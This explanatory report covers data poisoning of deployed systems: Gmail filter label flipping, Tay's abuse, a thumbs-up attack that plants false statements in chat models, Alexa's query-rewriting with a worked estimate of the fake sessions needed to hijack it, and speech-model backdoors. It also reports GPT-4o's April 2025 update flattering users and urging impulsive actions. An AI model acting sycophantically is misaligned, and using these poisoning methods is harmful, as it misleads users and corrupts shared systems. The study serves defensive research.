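Spammers usually want their own messages to reach the inbox, and a "not spam" button lets them give the filter false labels. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as not spam, to shift the line that Gmail's filter draws between spam and legitimate mail. Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

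This is good evidence that organised groups poison consumer products, since it comes from the company under attack. It is weaker evidence of how well they succeed, because Bursztein gives no figures for how far any attempt moved the filter. Gmail was a harder target than SpamBayes because it combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a spammer who skewed one part still had to get past the others. Bursztein's main advice was to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for example by giving each further report from the same user less weight.

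### What Tay learned and what it repeated

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of data poisoning. Microsoft launched Tay, which wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting that Hitler was right and agreeing that 9/11 was probably an inside job. It was offline by that evening.

Microsoft apologised two days later in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blaming the failure on a "critical oversight for this specific attack". A spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Both statements are at least as consistent with users misusing a feature as with users poisoning Tay's training.

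Tay had a feature that made it post whatever text a user wrote after "repeat after me". The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) compiled a timeline from Twitter and the message board 4chan. 4chan users had been baiting Tay since 11 that morning but, in the blogger's view, had not poisoned it. At about 16:50 somebody found the command by chance, and five minutes later there were instructions on 4chan. A press report archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, was based on a search of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and attributed many of the nastiest to this kind of copying.

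A chatbot can repeat text on command without being changed by it. A blogger first wrote that phrases Tay repeated this way had entered its language system and come out again in later conversations, which would have been poisoning. The blogger withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none.

Tay also posted some offensive tweets without the command. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". A later retrospective in the AI Incident Database takes this as a sign that Tay had absorbed what trolls taught it. The blogger thought it looked like an ordinary blunder by a program that builds sentences from a large body of text and had linked three related ideas to the wrong person. Neither account traces the sentence to anything a user had told Tay, and without Microsoft's logs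 outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Tay is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, though it is strong evidence that strangers will organise against a public bot within hours of its launch. The blog also quotes a clearer example, though only an anecdote from a web forum. A hobbyist's chatbot turned racist a day or two after launch, apparently because of one particularly abusive person whose messages were in the logs. Months later, after many other conversations, it still made occasional racist remarks.

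### One user's thumbs

Companies that train chat assistants on user feedback collect conversations and ratings, and from time to time fine-tune the model on some of them. A thumbs-up button seems hard to abuse, because users can rate a reply but cannot write it, and one person's ratings are a tiny part of the total. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested how much protection these limits give.

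The attacker has an ordinary account and no access to the training system. They ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then give the false one a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. The training data then includes a false statement that the model wrote itself, rated as a good reply. The random choice matters because training can only reinforce statements the model sometimes makes, and has little effect on those it always makes.

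The main experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from single ratings. It compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity

$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is positive if the reply has become more likely than it was in the reference copy. The loss on one rated reply is

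$$1-\sigma\big(f\,\beta\,(r-z_0)\big)$$

where $f$ is $1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down, $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the replies the model would give. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted replies more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a reply is true.

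Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 rated replies, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public feedback dataset. They then tested the model without the coin-flip instruction, asking it either to choose between a true and a false answer or to answer an open question.

| False content | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
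|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag" | Chose the false answer 5% of the time before the attack, and 51% or 65% after it | Went back to its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | Went back to its original answers |
| Code that skips a website security check | 53% after | Wrote the insecure code 60% of the time |

The higher figure for the wag comes from adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the attacker's prompt, which ties the false answer more closely to the question later users would ask. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

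For the financial news, the number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. When 100 planted ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. This matches the toy case of the made-up word, where genuine data on other subjects did not weaken the planted signal.

The attack was much less effective on open questions, which is how people normally use a chatbot. For the wag and the financial news, it failed on training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, even when up to 40% of them were planted. The model gave false answers only when 5,000 ratings in a set of 10,000 were planted, and then just 16% of the time. Getting it to write insecure code was easier, perhaps because it could already write such code and only had to be trained to do so more often.

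When Hillel and colleagues put the false answers directly into the training data, with no coin flip, the model gave them to 93% of open questions. The button therefore limits an attacker, since the same training is far more dangerous when outsiders can write the replies as well as rate them. The training method also mattered. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the reported effect was 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which seems to overstate the similarity.

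The experiments did not train any company's live model. They tested only the attack's first step on GPT-5, then a leading commercial model, which followed the random-choice instruction and gave the false statement 43% of the time. In a real product, the company also decides which ratings to train on, and 200 coin-flip prompts from one account should be easy to find. But an attacker could spread them over many accounts and vary the wording, as sellers of fake reviews do.

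### A live product that ordinary users moved

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

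ChatGPT became more flattering after OpenAI's April update, without any attack. OpenAI trains its models by having them write replies, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial individually, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

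OpenAI's pre-release tests failed in a way that also matters for poisoning. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained to please them. The measures in such trials include the same thumbs ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the figures. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good.

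An attacker would struggle to match the volume of feedback behind that update, but could aim for a much narrower effect. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because it affected conversations of every kind, whereas a false claim about one company's shares might come up in very few.

### Which assistants train on chats by default

The largest consumer assistants now learn from ordinary conversations as well as ratings. OpenAI says in the March 2026 version of *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations unless they opt out. This sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Google states on its help pages that Gemini's Keep Activity setting is on by default for adults, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists training generative AI models among the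 uses of saved activity.

Anthropic used to train Claude on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the new system as a choice, which new users make at sign-up and existing users had to make to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, interprets the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may use the data unless the user disables the setting.

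| Assistant (personal accounts) | Training on chats | If someone opts out but then rates a reply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user turns it off | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Gemini | On for adults unless the user turns it off | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats to improve its models |
| Claude | The user has to choose; the policy allows it unless the user disables it | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation and keep it for up to five years |

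OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic's 2025 change does not apply to them. All of these pages describe what the companies may do with a conversation, not how many conversations end up in training.

Opting out of training protects privacy but does little against poisoning. Attackers will leave the setting on, so each honest user who turns it off slightly raises the attackers' share of the remaining data. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that models already trained keep what they learned from a user's chats, even if the user later opts out.

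Separating feedback from users' identities to protect their privacy could also make it harder to follow Bursztein's advice to limit how much each user contributes. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company removes the link between feedback and the user's identity before using the feedback. Google likewise disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. A company that does this has to count each account's contributions first, because afterward it can't tell whether 200 matching ratings came from one person or 200.

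Google uses Gemini's audio recordings to improve its services only if the user agrees, but it trains on the transcripts of spoken chats when Keep Activity is on.

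## How smart speakers spread and how voice assistants learn from households, 2014 to 2026

Companies were training voice assistants on customers' requests years before they did the same with chatbots. Many of those requests come through smart speakers, which are internet-connected loudspeakers with microphones and an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa. Amazon began selling the first popular one, the Echo, in November 2014. Google followed in 2016 and Apple in 2018.

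### Devices sold and people who use them

In the United States, the share of people aged 12 and over who owned a smart speaker rose from 7% in 2017 to 33% in 2021, according to Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026). It stayed between 33% and 36% until 2025, then reached 39%, or about 112 million people, in January 2026. The latest survey had 2,050 respondents, half of them from a nonrandom sample, so part of the four-point rise may be noise.

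Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) puts the share at 35% in February 2026. The figure comes from a larger survey of 5,119 people, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a higher figure from the market research firm Parks Associates, which found a smart speaker or smart display in half of US internet households. Parks counted homes instead of people, included speakers with screens, and left out homes without internet.

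Amazon's own number is much bigger. Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa and Echo, said in January 2026 that the company had sold more than 600 million devices. He also said that 97% of the devices it had shipped could run Alexa+, the new generative AI version of the assistant, according to Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026). The total includes Fire TV products as well as Echo speakers, according to T3. It also includes devices that have since broken or are no longer used, and second and third speakers in the same home. Rausch said tens of millions of people regularly use Alexa, which would mean Amazon has sold at least six devices for every regular user.

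Sales may not grow much further. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts a 6% fall in shipments of speakers and displays in 2026. But people no longer need a speaker to use Alexa, since Amazon also offers it in a phone app and on a website.

### From the microphone to the log

An Echo listens on the device for its wake word, usually "Alexa". When it detects the word, it starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, where a more powerful program checks for the wake word again and ends the stream if it doesn't find it. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, and language understanding turns the text into an interpretation, such as "play music, album: Despicable Me". Alexa then carries out the action and speaks a reply.

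Some recordings in the logs are accidental. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* list a voice on the radio or television saying "Alexa" as one cause. Alexa+ customers with compatible devices also get a mode that accepts follow-up requests without the wake word, and it sometimes picks up a remark meant for someone else in the room.

The recording and its transcript go into the customer's account, and how long they stay there depends on a setting.

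| Customer's choice | Recording | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic deletion | Deleted 3 or 18 months after the last request in the chat | Deleted at the same time |
| Don't save recordings | Deleted once Alexa has processed the request | Kept for 30 days after the last request in the chat |

Amazon says it keeps those 30 days of transcripts partly to improve its services, so a customer who chooses not to save any recordings can still contribute text. Amazon may also keep using systems it trained on requests that were later deleted, and may keep copies it has already separated from the account. If Amazon found a group of fake households, deleting their recordings would leave those systems and copies in place.

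The people who review a small sample of requests also supply training data. Fortune (2019) described employees who transcribed customers' requests and fed the transcripts back to the software. A recording planted in that sample would attack the speech recogniser itself, a type of attack that researchers have studied separately. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), updated in May, state that Alexa's models also train on licensed material and public web pages.

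Until 28 March 2025, some Echo users could have their requests processed on the device instead of sending audio to the cloud. Amazon ended the option because its generative AI features rely on the cloud. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that the option worked on three models, only in US English, and that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. Amazon moved these customers to "Don't save recordings", and they lost voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*). The change affected their privacy but added almost nothing to the data that Amazon learns from.

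In a 2023 US court case, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion. The agency also alleged that Amazon kept transcripts in some databases even after parents requested deletion, and that it used unlawfully retained data to improve Alexa. Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, emphasized Amazon's alleged reason for keeping the recordings, which was to refine voice recognition.

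Amazon settled for $25 million but publicly disputed the claims and denied breaking the law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the court order requires the company to delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent objects. The order also bars Amazon from building or improving any product with voice data that customers have asked it to delete.

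The FTC's case against Amazon was about privacy, but it is relevant to poisoning because a company has to find every copy of a bad example to remove it completely. In its advice to other businesses, the FTC said that Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was failing to delete location data fully, and did not have the problem under control until early 2022. Planted requests would be harder to trace, since nobody would have asked Amazon to delete them.

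Apple and Google also treat audio recordings as more sensitive than transcripts. Apple announced in August 2019 that it would stop keeping recordings of Siri requests unless customers opted in, but would still use computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri. Google makes the same distinction for Gemini. These rules do little to limit poisoning, because a system that learns from the wording of requests needs only the transcripts.

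### How Alexa learns from second attempts

When Alexa gets a request wrong, many people try again in different words. Amazon built a system that collects these second attempts and applies them to other customers' requests. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a form of collaborative filtering. If the speech recogniser mishears enough requests for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons", and those customers then say "play imagine dragons", the system learns to replace the first request with the second. It makes the change without telling customers, because asking them to confirm would annoy them further.

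The system uses three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. It groups them into sessions, each a series of requests from one customer on one device with no more than 45 seconds between requests. It marks a session as a failure if the customer cuts Alexa off with something like "stop", or gives up after Alexa could not carry out the request. It marks every other session as a success, even if the customer never confirmed that Alexa got the request right.

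The program next treats all the sessions as paths through one network, whose points are interpretations of requests. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current point. The chance of moving from interpretation $i$ to interpretation $j$ is

$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{c(i,j)}{Z_i}$$

where $c(i,j)$ is the number of times $j$ came directly after $i$, and $Z_i$ is the number of times anything came after $i$, including an ending. The chance of going straight from $i$ to success is calculated in the same way. To decide whether it should replace a request $s$ with another request $t$, the system gives $t$ the score

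$$\Phi(t)=P(\text{success}\mid t)\,\sum_{n} P^{(n)}(t\mid s)$$

where $P^{(n)}(t\mid s)$ is the chance of being at $t$ exactly $n$ steps after $s$. If the best score is higher than the chance that $s$ succeeds without any help, the system has found a rewrite. In an illustration with three sessions, in which people try to play the album *Despicable Me*, the original request never succeeds, and the best alternative scores two-thirds.

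The real network had about a million interpretations. The program followed paths for at most five steps, which was enough for about 97% of them. It ran every day and stored its results as pairs of a request and its rewrite, such as "play babe shark" and "play baby shark". Alexa looks up these pairs before it interprets a request. When two rewrites conflicted, the newer one won.

The system has several safeguards against giving customers bad rewrites learned from the logs. The probabilities must be based on a minimum number of customers and interactions, which Ponnusamy and colleagues do not specify. The system also compares how often a rewrite and the original request fail, using a Z-test, a standard check on whether two rates differ by more than chance would explain. It blocks rewrites that fail more often, at a significance level of 0.01. A separate model classifies interactions as failures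 based on the request and Alexa's response. Staff also label a sample of traffic every week, and alarms go off if the daily figures change sharply.

Amazon tested its request-rewriting system on live customers for more than two weeks, and the requests it rewrote failed over 30% less often than without rewriting. Three months after release, rewrites that made things significantly better outnumbered those that made things significantly worse by 11.8 to 1. About one in 13 of the rewrites with a significant effect was therefore harmful, even without an attacker.

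One of the bad rewrites turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that such errors can arise when a request usually fails for a time and customers settle for something similar. The system then treats their second choice as what they originally meant. An attacker would try to cause the same error on purpose.

### How many households it would take

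In an invented example, a small band is called Harbor Lane, and 20 customers say "play harbor lane" once each over three months. Ten hear the band and ten give up. A rival has a popular song called "Harbor Rain", and 90% of requests for it succeed. The rival recruits people to ask for Harbor Lane, ask for "Harbor Rain" a few seconds later, and let the song play.

After $m$ of these fake sessions, the chance that "play harbor lane" succeeds without help is $10/(20+m)$. The score of the rewrite is

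$$0.9\times\frac{m}{20+m}$$

The total $20+m$ appears in both and cancels out, so the rewrite wins when $0.9m$ is greater than 10. Twelve fake sessions are enough, and one household could supply them in two weeks. The ten customers who gave up make no difference, because only genuine successes count against the attacker. If the band were famous and had 9,000 successful requests, the rival would need just over 10,000 fake sessions.

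If Amazon required 50 different customers to make the same switch before the system learned it, repeating the trick at home would no longer work, and the rival would need 50 households. But the rule would also apply to honest corrections. Only 20 genuine customers ever ask for Harbor Lane, so the system could never learn to help them.

The statistical test may not raise the number. Its effect depends on which requests it compares, and Ponnusamy and colleagues do not specify them. If it uses requests where people say "play harbor rain" themselves, the rewrite passes easily, because those requests succeed 90% of the time. If it uses rewritten requests, it can detect the problem only after the rewrite is live and customers are hearing the wrong song. Suppose 18 of the next 20 customers stop the song, compared with 10 failures in 20 before the attack. That difference is significant at the 0.01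 level, so the system withdraws the rewrite. Nine failures in the first ten would not have been enough. At this band's rate of requests, the correction would take most of three months.

The fake households could also weaken the test. If all 50 interrupt Alexa's first answer, the log would contain 60 failures in 70 requests for "play harbor lane", or 86%. A rewrite that failed 18 times in 20 would then not be significantly worse. Amazon could avoid this by comparing the rewrite with a new, randomly chosen group of customers who do not receive it, because that group's record would not include the old fake complaints.

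The rival has gained very little, because only 20 people ask for the band in three months. Requests that people often make but that usually fail would be better targets. If people made a request 10,000 times and it succeeded only 100 times, 112 fake sessions would be enough, unless genuine customers agreed on a better second attempt. The name of a new album that Alexa cannot find yet would be an example, and the "carter five" error shows that the system can get such a name wrong. A company might watch most closely for sudden agreement about requests that have been failing.

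The example leaves out much that would make a real attack harder. Fifty accounts that all make the same odd pair of requests would be easy to find, and the fake second attempt would compete with the different ones real customers make. But the rival might not need 50 speakers, because the Alexa app also accepts requests.

Ponnusamy and colleagues report no deliberate attack, and the failures they describe came from honest customers. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Unlike Google with its Gmail filter, Amazon has not published a count of attempts, and an outsider who heard the wrong song could not tell a planted rewrite from an ordinary mistake.

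### When rewrites feed back into the logs

Once a rewrite goes live, it changes the data that the next version learns from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alexa often mishears requests for Lorde's song "Team" as "play theme". After the system starts correcting this, the log shows "play theme" followed by a satisfied customer. The next round of training therefore treats "play theme" as a successful request and drops the rewrite. The failures return, the system learns the rewrite again, and the cycle repeats.

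Counting every rewrite as a separate step causes the opposite problem. If the system wrongly turns "play la da dee" into "play lady", the resulting complaints make the original request look worse than it is and so seem to justify the rewrite. The 2022 version weights each rewrite by its past performance, using the customer's own history if there is enough of it and everyone's otherwise. Amazon refreshed it daily in six languages and measured up to 31% fewer failures than with the older version.

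The new version uses a success rate once the uncertainty interval around it is narrower than 0.588, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the standard formula, that takes only four or five requests with mixed results, or two with the same result. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unstable for rare requests, where the more common group of customers decides the outcome. They say other parts of Alexa, which learn each customer's habits, handle many of those requests.

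They also point out that if a very popular rewrite suddenly goes bad, it may take about as many complaints as the rewrite had successes before the system stops using it. Many customers could get poor answers in the meantime. They suggest giving recent data more weight. Until that change is made, Amazon relies on separate blocks that it updates much more often than the rewriting system.

### Other parts of Alexa that learn from behaviour

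Amazon has also used customers' second attempts at a request to retrain language understanding, the stage that interprets the text. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which one model picks out requests that annoyed customers and another guesses what Alexa should have understood. The second model learns from failed requests paired with the customer's successful rephrasing. The process can run every week without human labels.

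To check the result, Park and colleagues compared the old and new versions on 2,000 requests. The new version was better on 367, worse on 196 and no different on most of the rest. The benefit was much less one-sided than for the rewriting system. A poisoned example would also be harder to remove here, because its effect would be in a model's parameters instead of in a list of rewrites that staff can read and delete.

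Learning from each customer's own history gives strangers less influence. Roshan-Ghias, Mathialagan and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents*, tested this kind of learning on requests to smart home devices. If the recogniser produces "launch room on" and the customer has often said "laundry room on", the system picks the familiar request. With four weeks of a customer's successful requests, the best model could fix 42% of the fixable errors while being right nine times out of ten. A similar model without that history could not reach this accuracy.

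A fake household cannot add anything to another customer's history, but people in that customer's home, including guests, can. Strangers still have some influence because the model that chooses among past requests also trains on pairs from many customers. They would have to change how the model chooses in general, though, instead of planting one replacement.

### Wrong answers from the web and the crowd

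The best-known dangerous answer from a smart speaker came from a web page, not from poisoned training data. In December 2021 a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and it told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a socket and touch the exposed prongs with a penny. The page had described this "penny challenge" to warn people about the craze. The girl did not try it, and Amazon said it had fixed the error.

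This was a retrieval fault, in which Alexa read out the wrong part of a page it had looked up. No one had planted the text to mislead it. Blocking the page or the question stops such a fault immediately.

Alexa Answers, which Amazon opened to the US public in 2019, let volunteers write replies to questions that Alexa could not answer. Strangers could mislead people much more directly this way than through the logs, because they could write the exact words Alexa would speak. But Alexa retrieved each reply from storage, so deleting a false one would remove the error.

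The distinction is less clear now that Alexa runs on generative models. Amazon states in its terms that it uses public web content both to train its models and to answer requests. Alexa+ also stores notes that customers ask it to remember, and Amazon warns that anyone using the device may be able to see them. A visitor's false note would affect later answers in that home until somebody deleted it, much like the instructions brands gave chatbots to remember them.

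### Whether more speakers mean more risk

For requests that everyone makes, such as well-known songs, a voice assistant becomes harder to poison as it spreads. Many more people can write to the logs of a product with 600 million devices than to those of one with a million, but the larger product also receives more genuine requests. In the Harbor Lane example, the number of fake sessions an attacker needs rises in step with the number of genuine successes.

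Growth in the number of speakers protects rare requests from poisoning much less than common ones. If millions of new owners mostly set kitchen timers, a band with 20 listeners still has about 20. Each new language and country also starts with its own small set of requests, so an attack that would fail in American English might succeed where Alexa has just arrived.

The number of devices sold is therefore a poor guide to whether the danger is high or low. A better measure is how many different customers have made a particular request in the past three months and how often Alexa got it right, but only Amazon has those figures. The surveys suggest that the number of American owners barely changed between 2021 and 2025, so any rise in risk over those years would have had another cause, such as cheaper fake accounts or systems that learn from less evidence.

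## Poisoned recordings in speech models, 2020 to 2026

Alexa's rewriting system learns from text that speech recognition has already produced. An attacker can also target the recogniser itself by planting recordings in its training audio. In *VENOMAVE*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) described what they believed was the first such attack. The final version, published in 2023, included more tests and a lower figure for one of the main results. Other researchers have since planted backdoors in speech models and poisoned systems that recognise people by voice. All of these results come from laboratories.

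### From sound to words

A speech recogniser first cuts a recording into short overlapping frames. It converts each frame into a list of numbers that keeps what distinguishes speech sounds and drops details such as room acoustics. A neural network then estimates which state, or small section of a word's sound, the frame belongs to. If "nine" has three states, $9_1$, $9_2$ and $9_3$, a recording of it should give a few frames of $9_1$, then some of $9_2$ and some of $9_3$. Finally, a decoder combines these estimates with rules about which states can follow which, finds the most probable sequence of states and outputs the corresponding words.

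Engineers call this design a hybrid system, and Alexa used it when Aghakhani and colleagues were writing. An end-to-end system does the whole job in one network.

A poisoning attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model mislabels one picture. But a spoken word covers many frames, and the attacker has to make the model misclassify enough of them, in an order that the decoder accepts as a different word. The attacker also can't attach false labels directly to frames, because a transcript gives the words but not their timing. The training program works out the timing by dividing each recording evenly among the states of its words, training a network on that division, and using the network to find a better one.

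Many image attacks also assume that the developer freezes a trained network and retrains only its last layer. But developers usually train hybrid speech recognisers from scratch, so the poison changes the internal representation that the attacker designed it for.

### Making 382 come out as 392

Suppose an attacker wants a trained speech recogniser to transcribe a recording of someone saying "three eight two" as 392. The attacker cannot change this recording but can alter a little of the training audio. In Aghakhani and colleagues' worked example, the "eight" lasts six frames.

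The attack begins by choosing which states those frames should turn into:

$$8_1\;8_2\;8_3\;8_4\;8_4\;8_5\;\longrightarrow\;9_1\;9_2\;9_2\;9_2\;9_3\;9_3$$

Other sequences would also decode as "nine", but this one resembles real recordings of the word, in which $9_2$ occurs three times as often as $9_1$. When Aghakhani and colleagues picked a valid sequence at random instead, the attack success rate fell from 83% to 60%. Each pair of states is now a separate poisoning problem. In the first, the attacker wants the network to classify a frame of $8_1$ as $9_1$.

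Next, the attack selects the training frames to alter. For the first pair it takes frames that already belong to $9_1$, from genuine recordings of "nine". It needs more of them if the original state is common, because genuine frames of $8_1$ pull the network back towards the right answer. The number is

$$\lceil r\cdot \text{freq}(8_1)\rceil$$

where $\text{freq}(8_1)$ is how often the state occurs in the training data and $r$ is the attacker's budget. A budget of 0.005 means five altered frames for every thousand genuine ones. The attack can spread them over several recordings, so that most of each recording stays clean.

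Finally, the attack adds noise to the selected frames until the network represents them much as it represents the target frame. This is feature collision, the method behind the cat picture that makes a model misread a dog. For one pair of states, the attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\big\|\Phi_m(x)-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Phi_m(x_p)\big\|^2}{\|\Phi_m(x)\|^2}$$

where $x$ is the target frame, $x_1$ to $x_P$ are the altered frames, and $\Phi_m$ is the internal representation in the $m$-th of $M$ substitute networks. The value is small when the altered frames surround the target closely enough that their average lands on it. The last layer of the network is a linear classifier, and if such a classifier assigns several points to $9_1$, it assigns everything between them to $9_1$ as well.

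The attacker uses substitute networks because the victim's network doesn't exist yet. After each round, the attacker trains new substitutes from scratch on the current poisoned data and adjusts the noise again. The process stops when a test recogniser makes the intended mistake, or after 20 rounds.

### What the attack achieved

Aghakhani and colleagues first tested the attack on a dataset of spoken digits with 4.2 hours of training audio. In each of 30 trials, they picked a recording of one digit and a random wrong digit for the recogniser to output. When they altered 25 seconds of audio, 0.17% of the total, the attack succeeded in 86.7% of trials, and the recogniser's accuracy on other recordings fell from 98.8% to 97.8%. When they altered only six seconds, the attack succeeded in 23% of trials.

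The attack worked almost as well when the attacker did not know the network's design or training settings. In another test the attacker had recordings from only half of the speakers. The attack worked in 86.7% of trials when the victim trained on the other half, and in 80% when the victim trained on all the speakers. With the same poison, doubling the clean data reduced the number of successful trials by two out of 30. Changing several digits at once was harder, with a success rate of 75% for two digits and 60% for three or four.

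The second dataset, Speech Commands, has 35 words such as "stop", "left" and "five", and about 23 hours of training audio. The attack worked in 11 of 15 trials (73.3%) with 0.14% of the audio poisoned. The abstract's figure of more than 80% therefore holds only for the digits.

Aghakhani and colleagues also played the target recordings through a small loudspeaker in a real room and picked them up with a phone. The recogniser made the intended mistake for 73% of the digits and 33% of the command words. These are good results for an attack that doesn't alter the sound at the time of use, but each target was the same recording every time. Other recordings of the attacked digit produced no more errors than recordings of the remaining digits, so someone who says "eight" in their own voice would be understood as usual. The method seems better suited to a sound that is identical every time, such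 as an advertisement, than to live speech.

In a listening test, 23 English speakers transcribed a mixture of poisoned and clean clips. They wrote the original words for 87% of the poisoned clips, so most of them count as clean-label poisoning. The researchers did not ask whether the clips sounded odd, and some probably did, because the noise in the altered frames had more than half the energy of the speech. When the researchers forced the noise closer to the limits of human hearing, the attack success rate fell to 43%, and listeners understood the words no better.

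Aghakhani and colleagues trained an end-to-end recogniser, with 17 times as many parameters as the hybrid one, on the 11 successful sets of poisoned commands, and only four of the attacks still worked. In another test, the victim trained a model on clean digits and used the poisoned ones only for fine-tuning, and the success rate was 63%.

### Sounds that set off a backdoor

An attacker can add a backdoor's trigger to anything a person says, so the backdoor is not tied to one recording. Researchers have tried ultrasonic tones, background noise, room echo, changes in speaking speed and emotional tone as triggers.

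Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, used rain, a whistle and a bird call as backdoor triggers. They attacked keyword-spotting models, which had to identify which of ten words from the Speech Commands dataset was spoken. They mixed the trigger sound into 5% of the training recordings and gave those recordings a false label. The attacks succeeded between 96% and almost 100% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean recordings by at most about two percentage points. On the same data, an ultrasonic trigger succeeded 15% of the time on one network and 2% on another, because the recordings' sampling rate was too low to preserve it.

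A backdoor triggered by a natural sound can be set off without an attacker present, for example by real rain. Xin and colleagues tested this by recording people speaking over summer cicadas, and report that the success rate stayed high. They also point out that common sounds are easier for others to discover as triggers. A product that misheard its owners whenever it rained would soon attract complaints, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a rarer sound and would have to wait longer for it to occur.

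Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, attacked spoken-language understanding models, which output the meaning of a command as an action, an object and a place. They wanted a short car horn to turn "activate" into "deactivate". A clean-label attacker cannot relabel an "activate" command, so they took genuine "deactivate" commands, altered them slightly until a substitute model mistook them for "activate", and added the horn. Because the altered speech now suggests "activate", the horn is the most reliable remaining clue to the correct label, "deactivate".

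With 10% of the recordings poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.8%. The abstract gives this as 10% of the training data, but it was 10% of the eligible recordings, those labeled "deactivate", so the true poisoning rate was lower. The same attack with false labels reached 99.5% with only 2% of its eligible recordings poisoned. Li Xinyuan and colleagues narrowed the gap by poisoning the commands that were already hardest for the substitute model, which gave 99.3% at 1.5%. That run was lucky, as ten repetitions with different random starting points averaged 71.7%, compared with 93.5% for ten repetitions at 10%. The horn also had to be fairly loud, and the attack almost always failed when the horn was 40 decibels quieter than the speech during training.

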